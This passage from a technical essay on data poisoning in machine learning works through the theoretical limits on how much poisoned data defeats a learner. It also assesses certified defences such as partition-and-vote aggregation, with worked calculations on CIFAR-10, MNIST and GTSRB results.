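| C | 20.0% | 20.5% | 20.0% |

The overlap adds up to 99%, and the distance δ is the remaining 1%, or 0.01.

A coupling is a way of drawing two examples together so that the first follows U and the second follows V. In 99% of cases, we draw one example from the overlap and use it for both. In the other 1%, the first example is an A and the second is a B or a C with equal probability. The first is then an A in 49% + 1% = 50% of cases, as U requires, and the second is an A in 49%, as V requires. The two examples differ with probability 0.01, and no coupling can make them differ less often, because A is one percentage point more common under U, so at least 1% of pairs must match an A with something else. The same construction works for any two distributions, and the two examples then differ with probability exactly δ.

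### Theorem 1: telling U from V takes at least about 1/δ clean examples

Draw n such pairs. The first members form a clean training set from U, and the second members form one from V. Each pair differs with probability δ, so the probability that any of them differs is at most nδ. If none does, the two training sets are identical and the learner treats them identically. For any yes-or-no question about the learner's behaviour, therefore,

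Pr[yes, given n examples from U] − Pr[yes, given n examples from V] ≤ nδ.

A learner that classifies x₀ correctly at least 90% of the time under both U and V predicts "yes" for x₀ with probability at least 0.9 under U and at most 0.1 under V. These probabilities differ by at least 0.8, so nδ ≥ 0.8, which means at least 80 examples when δ = 0.01. Replacing nδ with the exact probability that some pair differs, 1 − 0.99^n, raises the minimum to 161 (own calculation).

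For some pairs of distributions, 161 examples are enough for a learner to be right 90% of the time. Suppose that 1% of the examples are copies of x₀, labelled "yes" under U and "no" under V, and that everything else is the same. The distance is again 0.01. A learner that memorises the label of x₀ if it sees a copy, and guesses otherwise, is right about x₀ with probability 1 − ½ · 0.99^n, which reaches 90% at n = 161 (own calculation).

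The pair in the table is much harder to tell apart, even though its distance is the same. All three kinds of example occur in both worlds, so no single example can show which world the learner is in. The learner has to count examples to judge whether the share of A is closer to 50% or to 49%. Even the best method needs about 16,100 examples to be right 90% of the time. (This is our own calculation, which treats the counts as normally distributed. Dividing each squared difference in share by the average share and adding the results for the three kinds gives 0.000408, and 4 × 1.28² / 0.000408 ≈ 16,100.) Theorem 1 still holds here, but the minimum it gives is a hundred times lower than the number needed.

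There is also a general upper bound on the number of clean examples needed to tell U from V. A learner that knows both distributions can pick the event whose probability differs by δ, count how often it occurs in n examples, and choose the distribution that fits the count better. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far averages stray from their expected values, the learner is wrong with probability at most e^(−nδ²/2). This bound falls to 10% at n ≈ 4.6/δ², or about 46,000 examples for δ = 0.01 (own calculation). The number of clean examples needed to choose between two known distributions therefore lies between order 1/δ and order 1/δ².

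### Theorem 2: changing about δN examples makes U pass for V

The attacker can use the same coupling to replace each example in a training set drawn from U with a randomly drawn partner. Here, he leaves every B and C alone and replaces each A with probability 1/50, since 1% is a fiftieth of 50%. With N = 1,000,000, he replaces about 10,000 of the 500,000 As, half with Bs and half with Cs. The poisoned set then has exactly the distribution of a clean set from V.

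On average this takes δN replacements. As with the label swap, Wang and colleagues count each replacement as one change, but symmetric distance counts it as two, so the average distance is 2δN, or 20,000 changes in the example.

This attacker needs to know U and V, but he doesn't need to know the learner, because the same replacements defeat every learner that is right about V. He can also decide about each example without looking at the others.

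If we only want to reduce the learner to a coin flip, we can make the attack cheaper by letting the attacker poison the data in whichever world is the true one (own calculation):

| Training set | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data from U | 500,000 | 300,000 | 200,000 |
| Clean data from V | 490,000 | 305,000 | 205,000 |
| Halfway between, by replacement | 495,000 | 302,500 | 202,500 |
| Common result, by insertion alone | 500,000 | 305,000 | 205,000 |

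The attacker can reach the halfway mixture by replacing 5,000 examples, whether U or V is true. The learner then sees the same data in both cases, so it can't be right more than half the time in both. An attacker who can only insert examples needs 10,000 of them, which are 5,000 Bs and 5,000 Cs if U is true, or 10,000 As if V is true.

### Limits on overall error

Kearns and Li prove a limit on a classifier's overall error by constructing two distributions that look alike to the learner. Under malicious noise, each training example is genuine with probability 1 − η, and otherwise the attacker chooses it. No learner can guarantee an error below ε unless η is below ε/(1 + ε).

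The proof uses four inputs, u, v, w and x, and two possible true classifiers. Both classifiers label v "yes" and x "no". The first also labels u "yes" and w "no", and the second does the reverse. The learner may ask for positive or negative examples. If ε = 10%, genuine positive examples are v 90% of the time whichever classifier is true. The other 10% are u if the first classifier is true and w if the second is.

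Suppose the attacker controls one example in eleven. When the learner asks for a positive example and the attacker controls the answer, he supplies w if the first classifier is true and u if the second is. In both cases, the learner receives u with probability 1/11, v with probability 9/11 and w with probability 1/11 (own calculation). The same happens with negative examples, with x in place of v. Whichever label the learner gives u, it is wrong in one of the cases, on 10% of the positive examples or on 10% of the negative ones. Kearns and Li call this the method of induced distributions, because the attacker and the true distribution together induce the distribution the learner sees.

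The limit holds however much data and computing time the learner has, and it is far stricter than the limit for random label errors. Kearns and Li cite earlier work showing that learners for many classes of classifiers can tolerate random flips at any fixed rate below one half. Random flips weaken the evidence for the true classifier without adding up to evidence for one particular alternative.

The tolerable rate falls further if the learner sees only positive examples. Kearns and Li show this with t possible truths, each of which excludes a different one of t rare inputs. The other t − 1 rare inputs each appear among the genuine positive examples with probability ε/(t − 1). If the attacker inserts the excluded input equally often, the learner can't tell which of the t inputs is fake, so the tolerable rate is below ε/(t − 1). For rules of the form "has feature 1 and feature 4 and …" over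 101 features, with ε = 10%, it is below 0.1% (own calculation). The attacker needs less poisoned data here because he has to match the frequency of only one rare input, much as in the memorisation task.

With both kinds of examples, however, the limit on overall error does not scale as 1/n. Blanc and colleagues note that, with unlimited computing time, choosing the classifier that agrees with the most training examples achieves an error of order η for every learnable class. More flexible classes need more clean examples to reach a given ε, but the tolerable share of poison stays at order ε.

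Blanc and colleagues also describe a conversion by Kearns and Li that runs in reasonable time. It turns a learner that needs n clean examples into one that tolerates malicious noise at a rate of order (log n)/n. For n = 1,000, the rate is about 0.7%, or about seven times 1/n. At that rate, a batch of 1,000 examples is free of poison about once in a thousand tries, since e^(−6.9) ≈ 0.001 (own calculation). A learner can therefore train on many batches and use further data to pick a classifier with low overall error, though this helps only against untargeted attacks.

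In malicious noise, chance decides which examples the attacker controls. Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (2002), in *PAC learning with nasty noise*, gave the attacker more power by letting him see the whole clean sample before choosing which examples to replace. Only the number he may replace is random, with an average share of η. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, restates their lower bound. Suppose two possible labeling functions differ only on a single input x*, which makes up a share 2η of the data. The attacker changes half of the labels on x*, an η share of the data, so the labels on x* are evenly split whichever function is correct. A classifier that always gives x* the same label then has an error of 2η under one of the two functions.

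If the classifier may answer at random, it can flip a coin on x* and limit the damage to η. Blanc works out the best achievable error for several kinds of noise. For η = 1%, his formulas give the following values (own calculation):

| Noise | Fixed answers | Random answers allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 1.01% | 0.51% |
| Nasty, unknown distribution of inputs | 2% | 1.5% |
| Nasty, known distribution of inputs | 2% | 1% |

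The conjecture already allows random answers, so the gains in the right-hand column do not contradict it. The nasty-noise construction also agrees with it for the input x*. If 2% of the examples show x*, a learner needs 80 clean examples to be right about it 90% of the time, so N/n is 12,500 for a million examples. The attacker has to change 10,000 labels, which is close to that figure (own calculation).

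Learning just below the malicious-noise limit is possible but takes a lot of data. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* shows that minimising disagreements with the sample can require at least about dε/s² examples, where d is the VC dimension and s is the distance between the noise rate and the limit. For ε = 10%, the limit is 9.09%. With constants set to one, the requirement rises from about 840 examples per unit of d at 8% noise to about 121,000 at 9% (own calculation).

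Mahloujifar (2018) points out that Kearns and Li's result relies on carefully chosen distributions, whereas the conjecture concerns the given distribution. To apply the general argument to the conjecture, we need a second distribution close to the given one but with a different answer for x₀.

### The same distance in robust statistics

Robust statistics studies how to estimate quantities such as averages when some of the data are corrupt. *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (2019) sets out a bound due to David Donoho and Richard Liu. Suppose the true distribution belongs to a known family, and corruption moves it by a distance of at most η. The statistician picks the member of the family closest to the corrupted distribution. That member is also within η of the corrupted distribution, so it is within 2η of the truth. The error is therefore at most the modulus of continuity, which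 is the largest difference between the answers for any two members of the family within 2η of each other.

Donoho and Liu (1988) proved in *The "Automatic" Robustness of Minimum Distance Functionals* that this method is nearly the best possible. Its sensitivity to corruption is at most twice the minimum. Its breakdown point, the share of corrupt data at which an estimate can become arbitrarily wrong, is at least half the best attainable. They also caution that such guarantees may not cover every realistic departure from the model. For example, a faulty instrument might alter every example by shifting all measurements slightly. This matters less for poisoning, because the attacker is limited by the number of examples they can corrupt.

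When data are unlimited, the bound determines the lethal dose to within a factor of two. Let δ be the distance from the true distribution to the nearest one the task allows that has a different answer for x₀. If the attacker replaces less than a δ/2 share of the data, the allowed distribution closest to the poisoned data is within δ of the truth, so it gives the right answer. If the attacker replaces a δ share, he can make the data look as if they came from the other distribution, and any learner that answers correctly for that distribution will get x₀ wrong. The lethal dose is therefore between δN/2 and δN replacements (own argument). Whether the conjecture holds then depends on whether n is of order 1/δ.

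This argument assumes that the learner sees the corrupted distribution itself, but it sees only a finite sample. Chen, Gao and Ren (2015) study the finite-sample case in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model*. In Huber's model, a share 1 − η of the data comes from the true distribution and a share η from any other distribution. Chen and colleagues find that the unavoidable error is, up to a constant factor, the larger of two terms. One comes from random sampling and shrinks as the sample size N grows, while the other is the modulus of continuity and does not shrink.

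For the centre of a bell-shaped cloud in p dimensions with unit variance, they show that no method can achieve a squared error below the order of

max(p/N, η²).

Tukey's median achieves the bound. It is the point deepest in the data, meaning that every line, plane or hyperplane through it leaves as many data points as possible on both sides. In one dimension it is the ordinary median. The ordinary average does much worse, because a single outlier can move it any distance. With N = 1,000,000 and p = 1, the two terms are equal at η = 0.1%, so about 1,000 outliers add no more error than ordinary sampling does (own calculation, with constants set to one).

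### Bell-shaped classes

Wang and colleagues apply their two theorems to a task they call isotropic Gaussian classification. There are K equally common classes, and the inputs of each class form a bell-shaped cloud with unit variance in every direction. The learner doesn't know the centres. The right label for x₀ is that of the class with the nearest centre. Let g be the amount by which the second-nearest centre is farther from x₀ than the nearest one, and let Δ be the total variation distance between two unit clouds whose centres are g apart. Then

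Δ = 2Φ(g/2) − 1,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For small g, this is about 0.4g. For example, g = 0.01 gives Δ ≈ 0.004. Wang and colleagues' own formula omits a factor of one half and gives twice that, which again affects only the constant.

For clean data, the proof of Lemma 6 moves the centre of the nearest class directly away from x₀ by slightly more than g. The runner-up becomes the nearest class, so the correct label for x₀ changes. Only the examples of one class differ, and they make up 1/K of the data, so the distance between the old and new distributions is only about Δ/K. By Theorem 1, a plausible learner therefore needs at least order K/Δ clean examples. More explicitly, a plausible learner must predict the old label with probability at least τ before the move and at most 1/K after it, so nΔ/K ≥ τ − 1/K, which gives n ≥ (Kτ − 1)/Δ (own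 calculation).

For poisoned data (Lemma 7), the attacker instead applies the replacements of Theorem 2 to examples of the runner-up class, so that its centre appears slightly closer to x₀ than the centre of the right class. This takes about ΔN/K replacements. The poisoned set has the distribution of a legitimate task in which the runner-up is the right answer, so a plausible learner gives the true label with probability at most 1/K.

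The rule that a plausible learner may give each wrong label a probability of at most 1/K is too strict when there are three or more classes. Suppose there are ten classes, and the two nearest to x₀ are almost equally close to it. With little data, a learner that estimates the centres and picks the nearest will choose the runner-up almost half the time, but the rule allows only 10%, so it excludes the most natural learner for the task. It would be enough to require that the right label be the most likely one, and both lemmas would then hold with 1/2 in place of 1/K as the attacker's goal (own argument). The problem doesn't arise with two classes, so the calculations below use K = 2.

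### Where the two lemmas fail to meet

Wang and colleagues conclude that their lemmas match the conjecture, since one contains K/Δ and the other Δ/K. But Lemma 6 gives only a lower bound on n. When the classes are nearly tied, no plausible learner succeeds with about that many examples, unlike in bijection uncovering.

Take two classes in one dimension, with centres at −1 and 1.01, and let x₀ be 0. The first class is closer by g = 0.01. With n clean examples, the learner has about n/2 from each class, so the average of each class has a variance of 2/n. The estimated difference between the two distances has a variance of 4/n, or a standard deviation of 2/√n. Picking the class with the nearer average is therefore right with probability about Φ(g√n/2). This reaches 90% when g√n/2 = 1.28, which gives

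n ≈ 6.57/g² ≈ 65,700.

No plausible learner can do better than the simple learner. It must favour whichever class is nearer, however slight the difference, so at an exact tie it must give each label a probability of 50%. Moving both centres by g/2, to −1.005 and 1.005, produces a tie. The best statistical test that is right half the time in the tied case is right with probability Φ(g√n/2) in the actual case, the same as the simple learner (own calculation).

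Lemma 6 gives a minimum of only 0.8/0.00399, or 201 examples, which is too low by a factor of more than 300. The reason is the same as in the example with A, B and C, where a single measurement is almost equally likely under either hypothesis and typically shifts the odds by about 1%. Over n examples, the useful evidence grows in proportion to ng² and the random variation in proportion to g√n, so the evidence outweighs the variation only once n is of order 1/g². Chen and colleagues' formula leads to the same requirement, because 1/N has to fall to about g².

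The attack, by contrast, has a cost of order g. With a million examples, the attacker replaces about 1,995, which is 3,990 insertions and removals. N/n is only about 15, so the attack uses about 262 times N/n. The discrepancy grows as the classes come closer to a tie (own calculations, with changes counted as insertions and removals):

| Gap g | Minimum n from Lemma 6 | Actual n | Share of N changed by the attack | 1/n |
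|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21 | about 657 | 4.0% | 0.15% |
| 0.01 | 201 | about 65,700 | 0.40% | 0.0015% |
| 0.001 | 2,006 | about 6,570,000 | 0.040% | 0.000015% |

The attack exceeds 1/n by a factor of about 26 in the first row, 262 in the second and 2,620 in the third. The factor would keep growing in further rows, so no fixed constant C covers them all, and Lemmas 6 and 7 do not prove the conjecture for this task. They come close to proving it only when g is not small, because 1/g and 1/g² then differ little.

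This doesn't refute the conjecture, since an attack that Wang and colleagues did not consider might need much less poison. Such an attack is doubtful, though, because Chen and colleagues' bound implies that a learner based on medians can tolerate a poisoned share of order g.

When a learner must choose between two known distributions, n is at most about 4.6/δ², so the distance δ is at most about 2.1/√n. An attacker therefore never has to replace more than about 2.1N/√n examples, and the guaranteed limit is of order N/√n. This limit drops to N/n only if n is close to 1/δ, as it is when a few rare examples provide all the evidence (own calculation). In the Gaussian example, N/√n is about 3,900, almost the same as the 3,990 changes that the attack uses.

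## Splitting the data and voting: the method said to reach the limit

Wang and colleagues argue that partition and vote, in the version that Levine and Feizi call Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), comes close to the upper limit on how much poison any learner can tolerate. If the conjecture is true, they say, no defence can tolerate more than a constant multiple of the poison that DPA can, as long as DPA trains its models with the most data-efficient method. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) calls voting among models trained on different parts of the data the most popular strategy for provable robustness to poisoning.

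### From examples to votes

The defender first picks a number of blocks, say 250, and a hash function, which is a fixed rule that turns each training example into a whole number. The remainder after dividing that number by 250 is the example's block number. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values. An image whose pixel values add up to 301,207 goes into block 207, because 301,207 = 1,204 × 250 + 207.

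The defender then trains one model on each block, using only that block's data. The training method, called the base learner, can be any ordinary method, including a deep neural network. To classify a new input, DPA has all 250 models predict a label and returns the label with the most votes. If two labels tie, DPA returns the one with the lower number.

The hash must depend only on the example itself, so that inserting or removing an example changes exactly one block. If the defender instead put the first 200 examples of a file into one block, the next 200 into another, and so on, an attacker could change all 250 blocks by inserting a single example at the top of the file, because this would push one example across every boundary.

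Training must also be repeatable, so that an unchanged block always produces the same model. Neural network training normally depends on the order of the examples and on random numbers. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the examples within each block and use the block's number as the random seed.

Splitting the data doesn't make training take very much computation, because each model is trained on so little of it. On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi needed 0.58 minutes on one graphics processor for each of 250 models, or about two and a half hours in total (own calculation). Prediction takes more computation, because every input has to pass through every model.

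### Half the lead

The certificate follows from counting votes. If an attacker makes r insertions or removals, at most r blocks change, and the other models stay exactly as they were. In the worst case, all r changed models had voted for the winning label and now vote for the runner-up. Each of them takes one vote from the winner and gives one to its rival, so the lead shrinks by 2r. The prediction is safe as long as some lead remains, or a tie that the winner would win. If the winner has v votes and a rival has w,

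certificate = (v − w − t) / 2, rounded down,

where t is 1 if the rival has the lower number and would therefore win a tie, and 0 otherwise. The defender calculates this for every rival and keeps the smallest result.

Suppose "cat" is label 3 and "dog" is label 5, and cat beats dog by 120 votes to 80. Twenty changes can at most produce a tie at 100, which cat wins, so the certificate is 20. If dog had won 120 to 80, the same tie would go to cat, so the certificate would be 19.

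The lead cannot exceed the number of blocks, so no certificate can exceed half that number. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and 250 blocks of 200 give at most 125, even when all the models agree. Levine and Feizi's results for DPA are far below this ceiling on CIFAR-10 and much closer to it on easier tasks. MNIST consists of handwritten digits, and GTSRB of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The median certificate is the number of changes that at least half of the test images provably survive with the right label (block sizes and ceilings are own calculations):

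| Data | Blocks | Examples per block | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Ceiling | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56% | 70% | 25 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35% | 56% | 125 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23% | 45% | 500 | none |
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77% | 96% | 600 | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 50% | 93% | 1,500 | 509 |
| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 74% | 89% | 25 | 20 |
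| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 36% | 56% | 50 | 4 |

With 1,000 blocks on CIFAR-10 there is no median certificate, because the vote classifies fewer than half of the images correctly even without poison. The loss of accuracy is the method's main drawback. In Suya and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary network trained on all of CIFAR-10 was right 95% of the time, compared with 70% for the vote of 50 models.

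The proof assumes the worst case, in which every change lands in a different block and makes a model that had voted correctly vote wrongly. An attacker who inserts a thousand examples into one block changes at most one vote. The pixel-sum hash ignores labels, so an image stays in its block when an attacker relabels it. Relabelling nine images therefore changes at most nine votes, and a certificate of nine covers it, even though it counts as nine removals and nine insertions.

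### Overlapping blocks and random samples

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) lets the blocks overlap. In one of its settings, the defender splits the data into 1,600 small pieces instead of 50 blocks and gives each piece to 32 of 1,600 models. Each model still trains on a fiftieth of the data, and each poisoned example still reaches a fiftieth of the models. The gain comes from counting the possible vote changes more carefully. DPA has to allow for a poisoned block turning a vote for the winner into a vote for the runner-up. When 32 models share a piece, some of them usually vote for the runner-up already, so poisoning those models can't add to the runner-up's votes.

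On CIFAR-10, this raised the share of test images with a certificate of at least ten from 46.4% to 50.3%, at the same clean accuracy but with 32 times as many models to train. Across the three datasets, the largest gains were between three and five percentage points. For given vote shares, the new certificate is always less than twice as large as DPA's. A poisoned piece lowers the lead by an average of (1 + m)/50 of the votes, where m is the lead as a share of all votes, and an attacker who picks the worst pieces can do at least that much damage. DPA's certificate allows for a loss of 2/50 per piece, so the new certificate is at most 2/(1 + m) times as large (own calculation).

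Bagging, a relative of DPA, trains each model on a random sample of the data, so an example may appear in many samples or none. This makes little difference to how many models the attacker reaches. With 60,000 examples, 50 labels per model and 200 flipped labels, Levine and Feizi calculate that an average of 15.4% of random samples contain a flipped label, compared with at most 16.7% of disjoint blocks. But a certificate for random samples is exact only with infinitely many models. With a finite number, the defender must estimate the vote shares and accept a small chance of error. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues report that DPA certified about 34% of test images against 20 poisoned examples, while random sampling certified less than 25% under a somewhat more general attack.

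### The argument that voting is optimal

The argument in Wang and colleagues' paper on the conjecture turns the certificate into a formula for its typical size. With b examples in each block, there are N/b blocks. Let margin(b) be the probability that a model trained on b clean examples gives x₀ the right label, minus the probability that it gives the most likely wrong one. The right label then leads by about margin(b) · N/b votes, and half of that is

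certificate ≈ N · margin(b) / (2b).

If b equals n, the clean sample requirement, and τ is 90%, the margin is at least 0.8, so DPA tolerates at least about 0.4 · N/n changes. If C · N/n changes defeat every learner, as conjectured, DPA is within a factor of C/0.4 of the best possible defence.

This conclusion depends on five premises:

- The conjecture holds. Only the two small tasks with finitely many inputs have a proof.
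- The base learner is the most data-efficient one for this input. This is an assumption, and for photographs nobody knows which learner that would be. A base learner that needs ten times as many examples to reach the same margin certifies a tenth as many changes.
- Its margin at n examples is at least some fixed constant. For the best learner, this follows from the definition of n whenever τ is above one half. For a real network, the defender can estimate the margin from the votes.
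- The hash spreads the examples evenly, as if at random. This is also an assumption, but the defender can check it, and a failure makes certificates smaller without making them invalid.
- Constant factors don't matter. This is a convention of the theory, and a defender with a fixed dataset may well disagree.

Uneven blocks lower the models' average accuracy, because a model loses more accuracy from 20 missing examples than it gains from 20 extra ones. Levine and Feizi measured the effect for label-flipping attacks, where the defender can trust the images and split them evenly. Even blocks raised the median certificate from 460 to 485 with 1,200 blocks on MNIST, but only from 387 to 392 with 1,000 blocks on CIFAR-10.

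Voting can lose a much larger constant factor. In the matching task with 100 inputs and 100 labels, n is 220, and a vote among models trained on 220 examples each certifies about 2,000 changes out of a million. Smaller blocks raise this to about 5,000. But a learner that looks for the best matching in the whole training set tolerates about 20,000, because it combines evidence about different inputs that is split among the voting models (own calculations). All of these numbers are proportional to N/n, so the vote scales optimally here, but it loses at least a factor of four.

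Voting may not be optimal for a task where the conjecture fails. In the nearly tied Gaussian task with g = 0.01, n is about 65,700, and a vote among models trained on n examples each certifies only about six changes in a million training examples (own calculation). When the true rule belongs to a class known in advance, learning theory offers a voting learner whose error rate is proved without relying on the conjecture.

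### Choosing the block size

Setting b to n is convenient for the proof, but it is rarely the best choice. The defender wants to maximise margin(b)/b, and a model can have a high ratio while being wrong almost half the time. The threshold task shows how far this can go. With a million training examples and the same halfway rule as before, the certificates for the input 50.1 are (own calculations):

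| Examples per block | Blocks | One model is right about 50.1 | Margin | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 500 | 99% | 98% | about 245 |
| 805 | 1,242 | 90% | 80% | about 497 |
| 200 | 5,000 | 66% | 33% | about 824 |
| 50 | 20,000 | 55% | 9.5% | about 952 |

The models in the bottom row are barely more accurate than a coin flip, but their vote certifies almost four times as many changes as the vote of the nearly perfect models in the top row. The number of changes it certifies is also close to the roughly 1,000 insertions that defeat every unbiased learner on this input.

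Blocks can't shrink without limit, because the lead also varies by chance. With 20,000 blocks, the lead's standard deviation is about 141 votes, so the certificate typically varies by about 70 between training sets. If an input's margin is smaller than about one divided by the square root of the number of blocks, the correct label can lose the vote by chance alone (own calculation).

In the threshold task, a single example in the right place can settle the answer, so even tiny blocks contribute useful votes. But neural networks often need a certain amount of data before they learn anything useful. Below that amount, the margin and the certificate are close to zero, however many blocks there are. Enlarging such small blocks strengthens the certificate as long as 1% more examples per block raises the margin by more than 1%. If the best size lies between the extremes, 1% more examples at that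 size raises the margin by exactly 1% (own calculation).

Levine and Feizi's results show both patterns. On MNIST, going from 50 to 20 examples per block lowered the accuracy of a single model from 77% to 50% but raised the median certificate from 448 to 509. On CIFAR-10, going from 1,000 to 200 examples per block lowered the median certificate from nine to five. Certifying nine changes with 50 blocks requires the right label to lead by 18 votes, a margin of 36%. Certifying five with 250 blocks requires a margin of only about 4%, so the margin fell by a larger factor than the block size (own calculation).

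The best size also depends on how much poison the defender expects. The share of CIFAR-10 test images that DPA certified, as Wang and colleagues report it, was:

| Changes to withstand | 50 blocks | 250 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (accuracy on clean data) | 70.2% | 55.8% |
| 10 | 46.4% | 44.3% |
| 20 | 19.4% | 34.0% |

With 50 blocks, withstanding 20 changes requires a lead of 40 votes, so at least 40 of the 50 models must be right. With 250 blocks, the same lead is only 16% of the votes (own calculation). A defender who trains one set of models for all inputs has to compromise between them.

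### Doubling the certificate with better training

If DPA is optimal up to a constant, the way to strengthen the defence is to use a base learner that needs less data. In 2022, Wang and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. They kept Levine and Feizi's network design but trained it with AutoAugment, a set of ready-made rules for distorting training images, which lets a network learn more from each image. They also used smaller batches and trained for longer, making 600 passes through the data on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on GTSRB instead of 200.

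Wang and colleagues first trained single models on between 1/50 and 1/500 of each dataset. The new models matched the old ones' accuracy with half as much data on CIFAR-10 and a quarter to a third as much on GTSRB. The team then increased the number of blocks until a single model's accuracy fell to its old level, and compared the certificates. For a similar share of certified test images, DPA tolerated about twice as many changes on CIFAR-10 and more than three times as many on GTSRB than with the old models.

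The certificate formula predicts this result, since dividing b by two, three or four at the same margin multiplies N · margin(b)/(2b) by that number. Equal accuracy doesn't strictly guarantee equal margins, because one learner's errors may all fall on the same wrong label while another's are scattered, so the formula alone didn't guarantee the result. But the experiment would have come out the same way if the conjecture were false, because the formula follows from counting votes and doesn't depend on what other defences could achieve.

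The AutoAugment rules also carry information from outside the blocks. Wang and colleagues used two sets of rules on CIFAR-10, one developed for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. If developers tune the rules on data that an attacker may have poisoned, one poisoned example can affect every model, and the certificate no longer covers it. The ImageNet rules avoid this problem as long as nobody has poisoned ImageNet, and they doubled the certificates as well (own argument).

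### A defence that seemed to beat voting

Conversely, a defence that clearly beats DPA should yield a better base learner for it. The nearest-neighbour defence beat DPA on CIFAR-10, but lost its advantage once DPA's models compared images by the same edge features.

In Wang and colleagues' version, each model finds the training images in its block that lie within a fixed distance of the test image and votes for their most common label. If there are none, it abstains.

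DPA was almost bound to catch up in this way. The fixed-distance version of the original defence already gives every nearby training image one vote for its own label. This is the same as partition and vote with one image per block, where a model abstains if its image isn't nearby (own argument). The comparison therefore shows that the advantage came from the description of the images, not from a better way of combining votes. It doesn't rule out a better defence.

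### Trusted images and pretrained features

The largest certificates come from base learners that have already learned a great deal before they are trained on labels. In a variant of DPA for attackers who can only flip labels, Levine and Feizi first train a network on all the images without their labels. This network learns to convert each image into a short list of features, so each model then only has to learn which features go with which label.

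With 1,000 blocks of 50 labels each on CIFAR-10, a single model was right 76% of the time and the vote 89%. The median certificate was 392 flips, compared with nine for ordinary DPA. With 50 and 250 blocks, the median certificates were 25 and 124, at or just below the ceiling, so they were limited only by the number of blocks. The gain depends on the images being trustworthy, because an attacker who can insert or alter them can influence the features that all the models share.

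Levine and Feizi also tested the extreme case of one label per block, on the digits 1 and 7. They sorted the 13,007 training images into two groups by similarity, without using labels. Each label then counted as one vote on which group consists of 1s. The vote was right on 95.5% of test images, and all of these predictions were safe against 5,952 flipped labels, or 45.8% of the data. With b = 1 and a margin of 91.5%, the formula gives about the same number, 13,007 × 0.915 / 2 ≈ 5,950 (own calculation). The conjecture allows such high tolerance when a single label is nearly enough to learn the task, because N/n is then nearly the whole training set.

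*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on the need for many blocks. The usual certificate counts a model as lost as soon as one label in its block changes, although many models would give the same prediction after dozens of flips. The paper instead calculates, for each block, how many label flips would make its model predict each wrong label, and then finds the smallest combination of flips that changes the outcome of the vote. The calculation for each block is possible because a very wide neural network behaves like a simpler kind of model, whose prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels. When there are only two possible labels, the best attack is to flip the training labels with the largest weights first.

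On CIFAR-10, using features learned from unlabelled images, they certified a median of 219 flips with only ten blocks. Under the usual certificate, ten blocks could certify at most five (own calculation). With 1,000 blocks, the same kind of model certified 173. The difference was larger on MNIST, with 356 flips for 12 blocks and 82 for 1,200. These models used strong regularisation, which limits how closely a model can fit individual labels. With weak regularisation, more blocks helped at first.

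The median of 219 isn't directly comparable with Levine and Feizi's 392. Mohgaonkar and colleagues take the median only over images that the vote classifies correctly, which makes it larger, and they use a different base learner. The 219 figure also applies to infinitely wide networks and holds only approximately for real ones.

They then trained a single model on all of CIFAR-10, without splitting the data. It still had some certified predictions at 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels, whereas Levine and Feizi's vote had none beyond 500. On the digits 1 and 7, a single model kept a certified accuracy of nearly 80% at a number of flips that reduced the best vote's to zero. Mohgaonkar and colleagues ask whether splitting the data strengthens or weakens a base learner that is already robust.

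The CIFAR-10 model weights each training label only by how similar its image is to the test image, so it is itself a vote with one ballot per training example (own argument). The finding is therefore evidence against using large numbers of separate models, but not against voting. It also doesn't contradict the conjecture. If about 50 labels are enough for typical images when the features are good, N/n is about 1,000. Flipping 1,000 labels amounts to 2,000 insertions and removals, which is within a small constant factor of N/n (own calculation).

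Pretraining helps most when there are only a handful of labelled examples. *FCert* (2024) is a defence for this "few-shot" setting. It takes its features from a foundation model that someone else has trained on a large amount of other data, and compares the test image with the examples of each class. It bounds how far a given number of poisoned examples can shift each comparison, and certifies the prediction if the winning class stays closest. The certificate is tight, so one more poisoned example than the certified number can be enough to change the prediction. The certified numbers are necessarily small. With three examples per class, for instance, an attacker who controls three examples can replace a whole class (own calculation).

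### Attackers who can change the images

The figures are much lower when attackers can insert, remove and alter images. The median certificate on CIFAR-10 covers nine changes, or 0.018% of the training set, and better training doubles this to about 0.036%. An attacker who controlled 0.01% of a dataset of this size could alter five images. If each alteration can affect two blocks, the original certificate covers only four alterations, one too few, while the doubled one would be enough (own calculation). In 2026, Mohgaonkar and colleagues still described partition-based voting as the state of the art among certified defences against general poisoning.

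Rose and Oprea get larger certificates by assuming a limit on how much the attacker can change each image. They train every model on a random sample and add random noise to the images, which masks small alterations. For telling 1s from 7s, they certified over 45% of test images against an attacker who slightly alters 2% of the training images and also adds a trigger to the test image. An earlier method, which adds noise without sampling, certified almost no test images once the attacker could alter more than 0.5% of the training images. The advantage fades when the attacker can make larger alterations. On MNIST, doubling the permitted size of each alteration brought the certificates almost back down to those of plain random sampling. The method also takes a lot of computation, with 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10.

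Some kinds of data can hardly be split. In a graph, such as a network of papers that cite one another, labels are scarce and each block loses most of the links between papers. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) reports that with more than about 30 blocks of links, the vote was less accurate than a model that ignores links entirely. A modified method generally restored accuracy to between 70% and 80%. But when the attacker could poison both labels and links, the data supported only about ten blocks, and the method could certify hardly any predictions against even one poisoned label or link.

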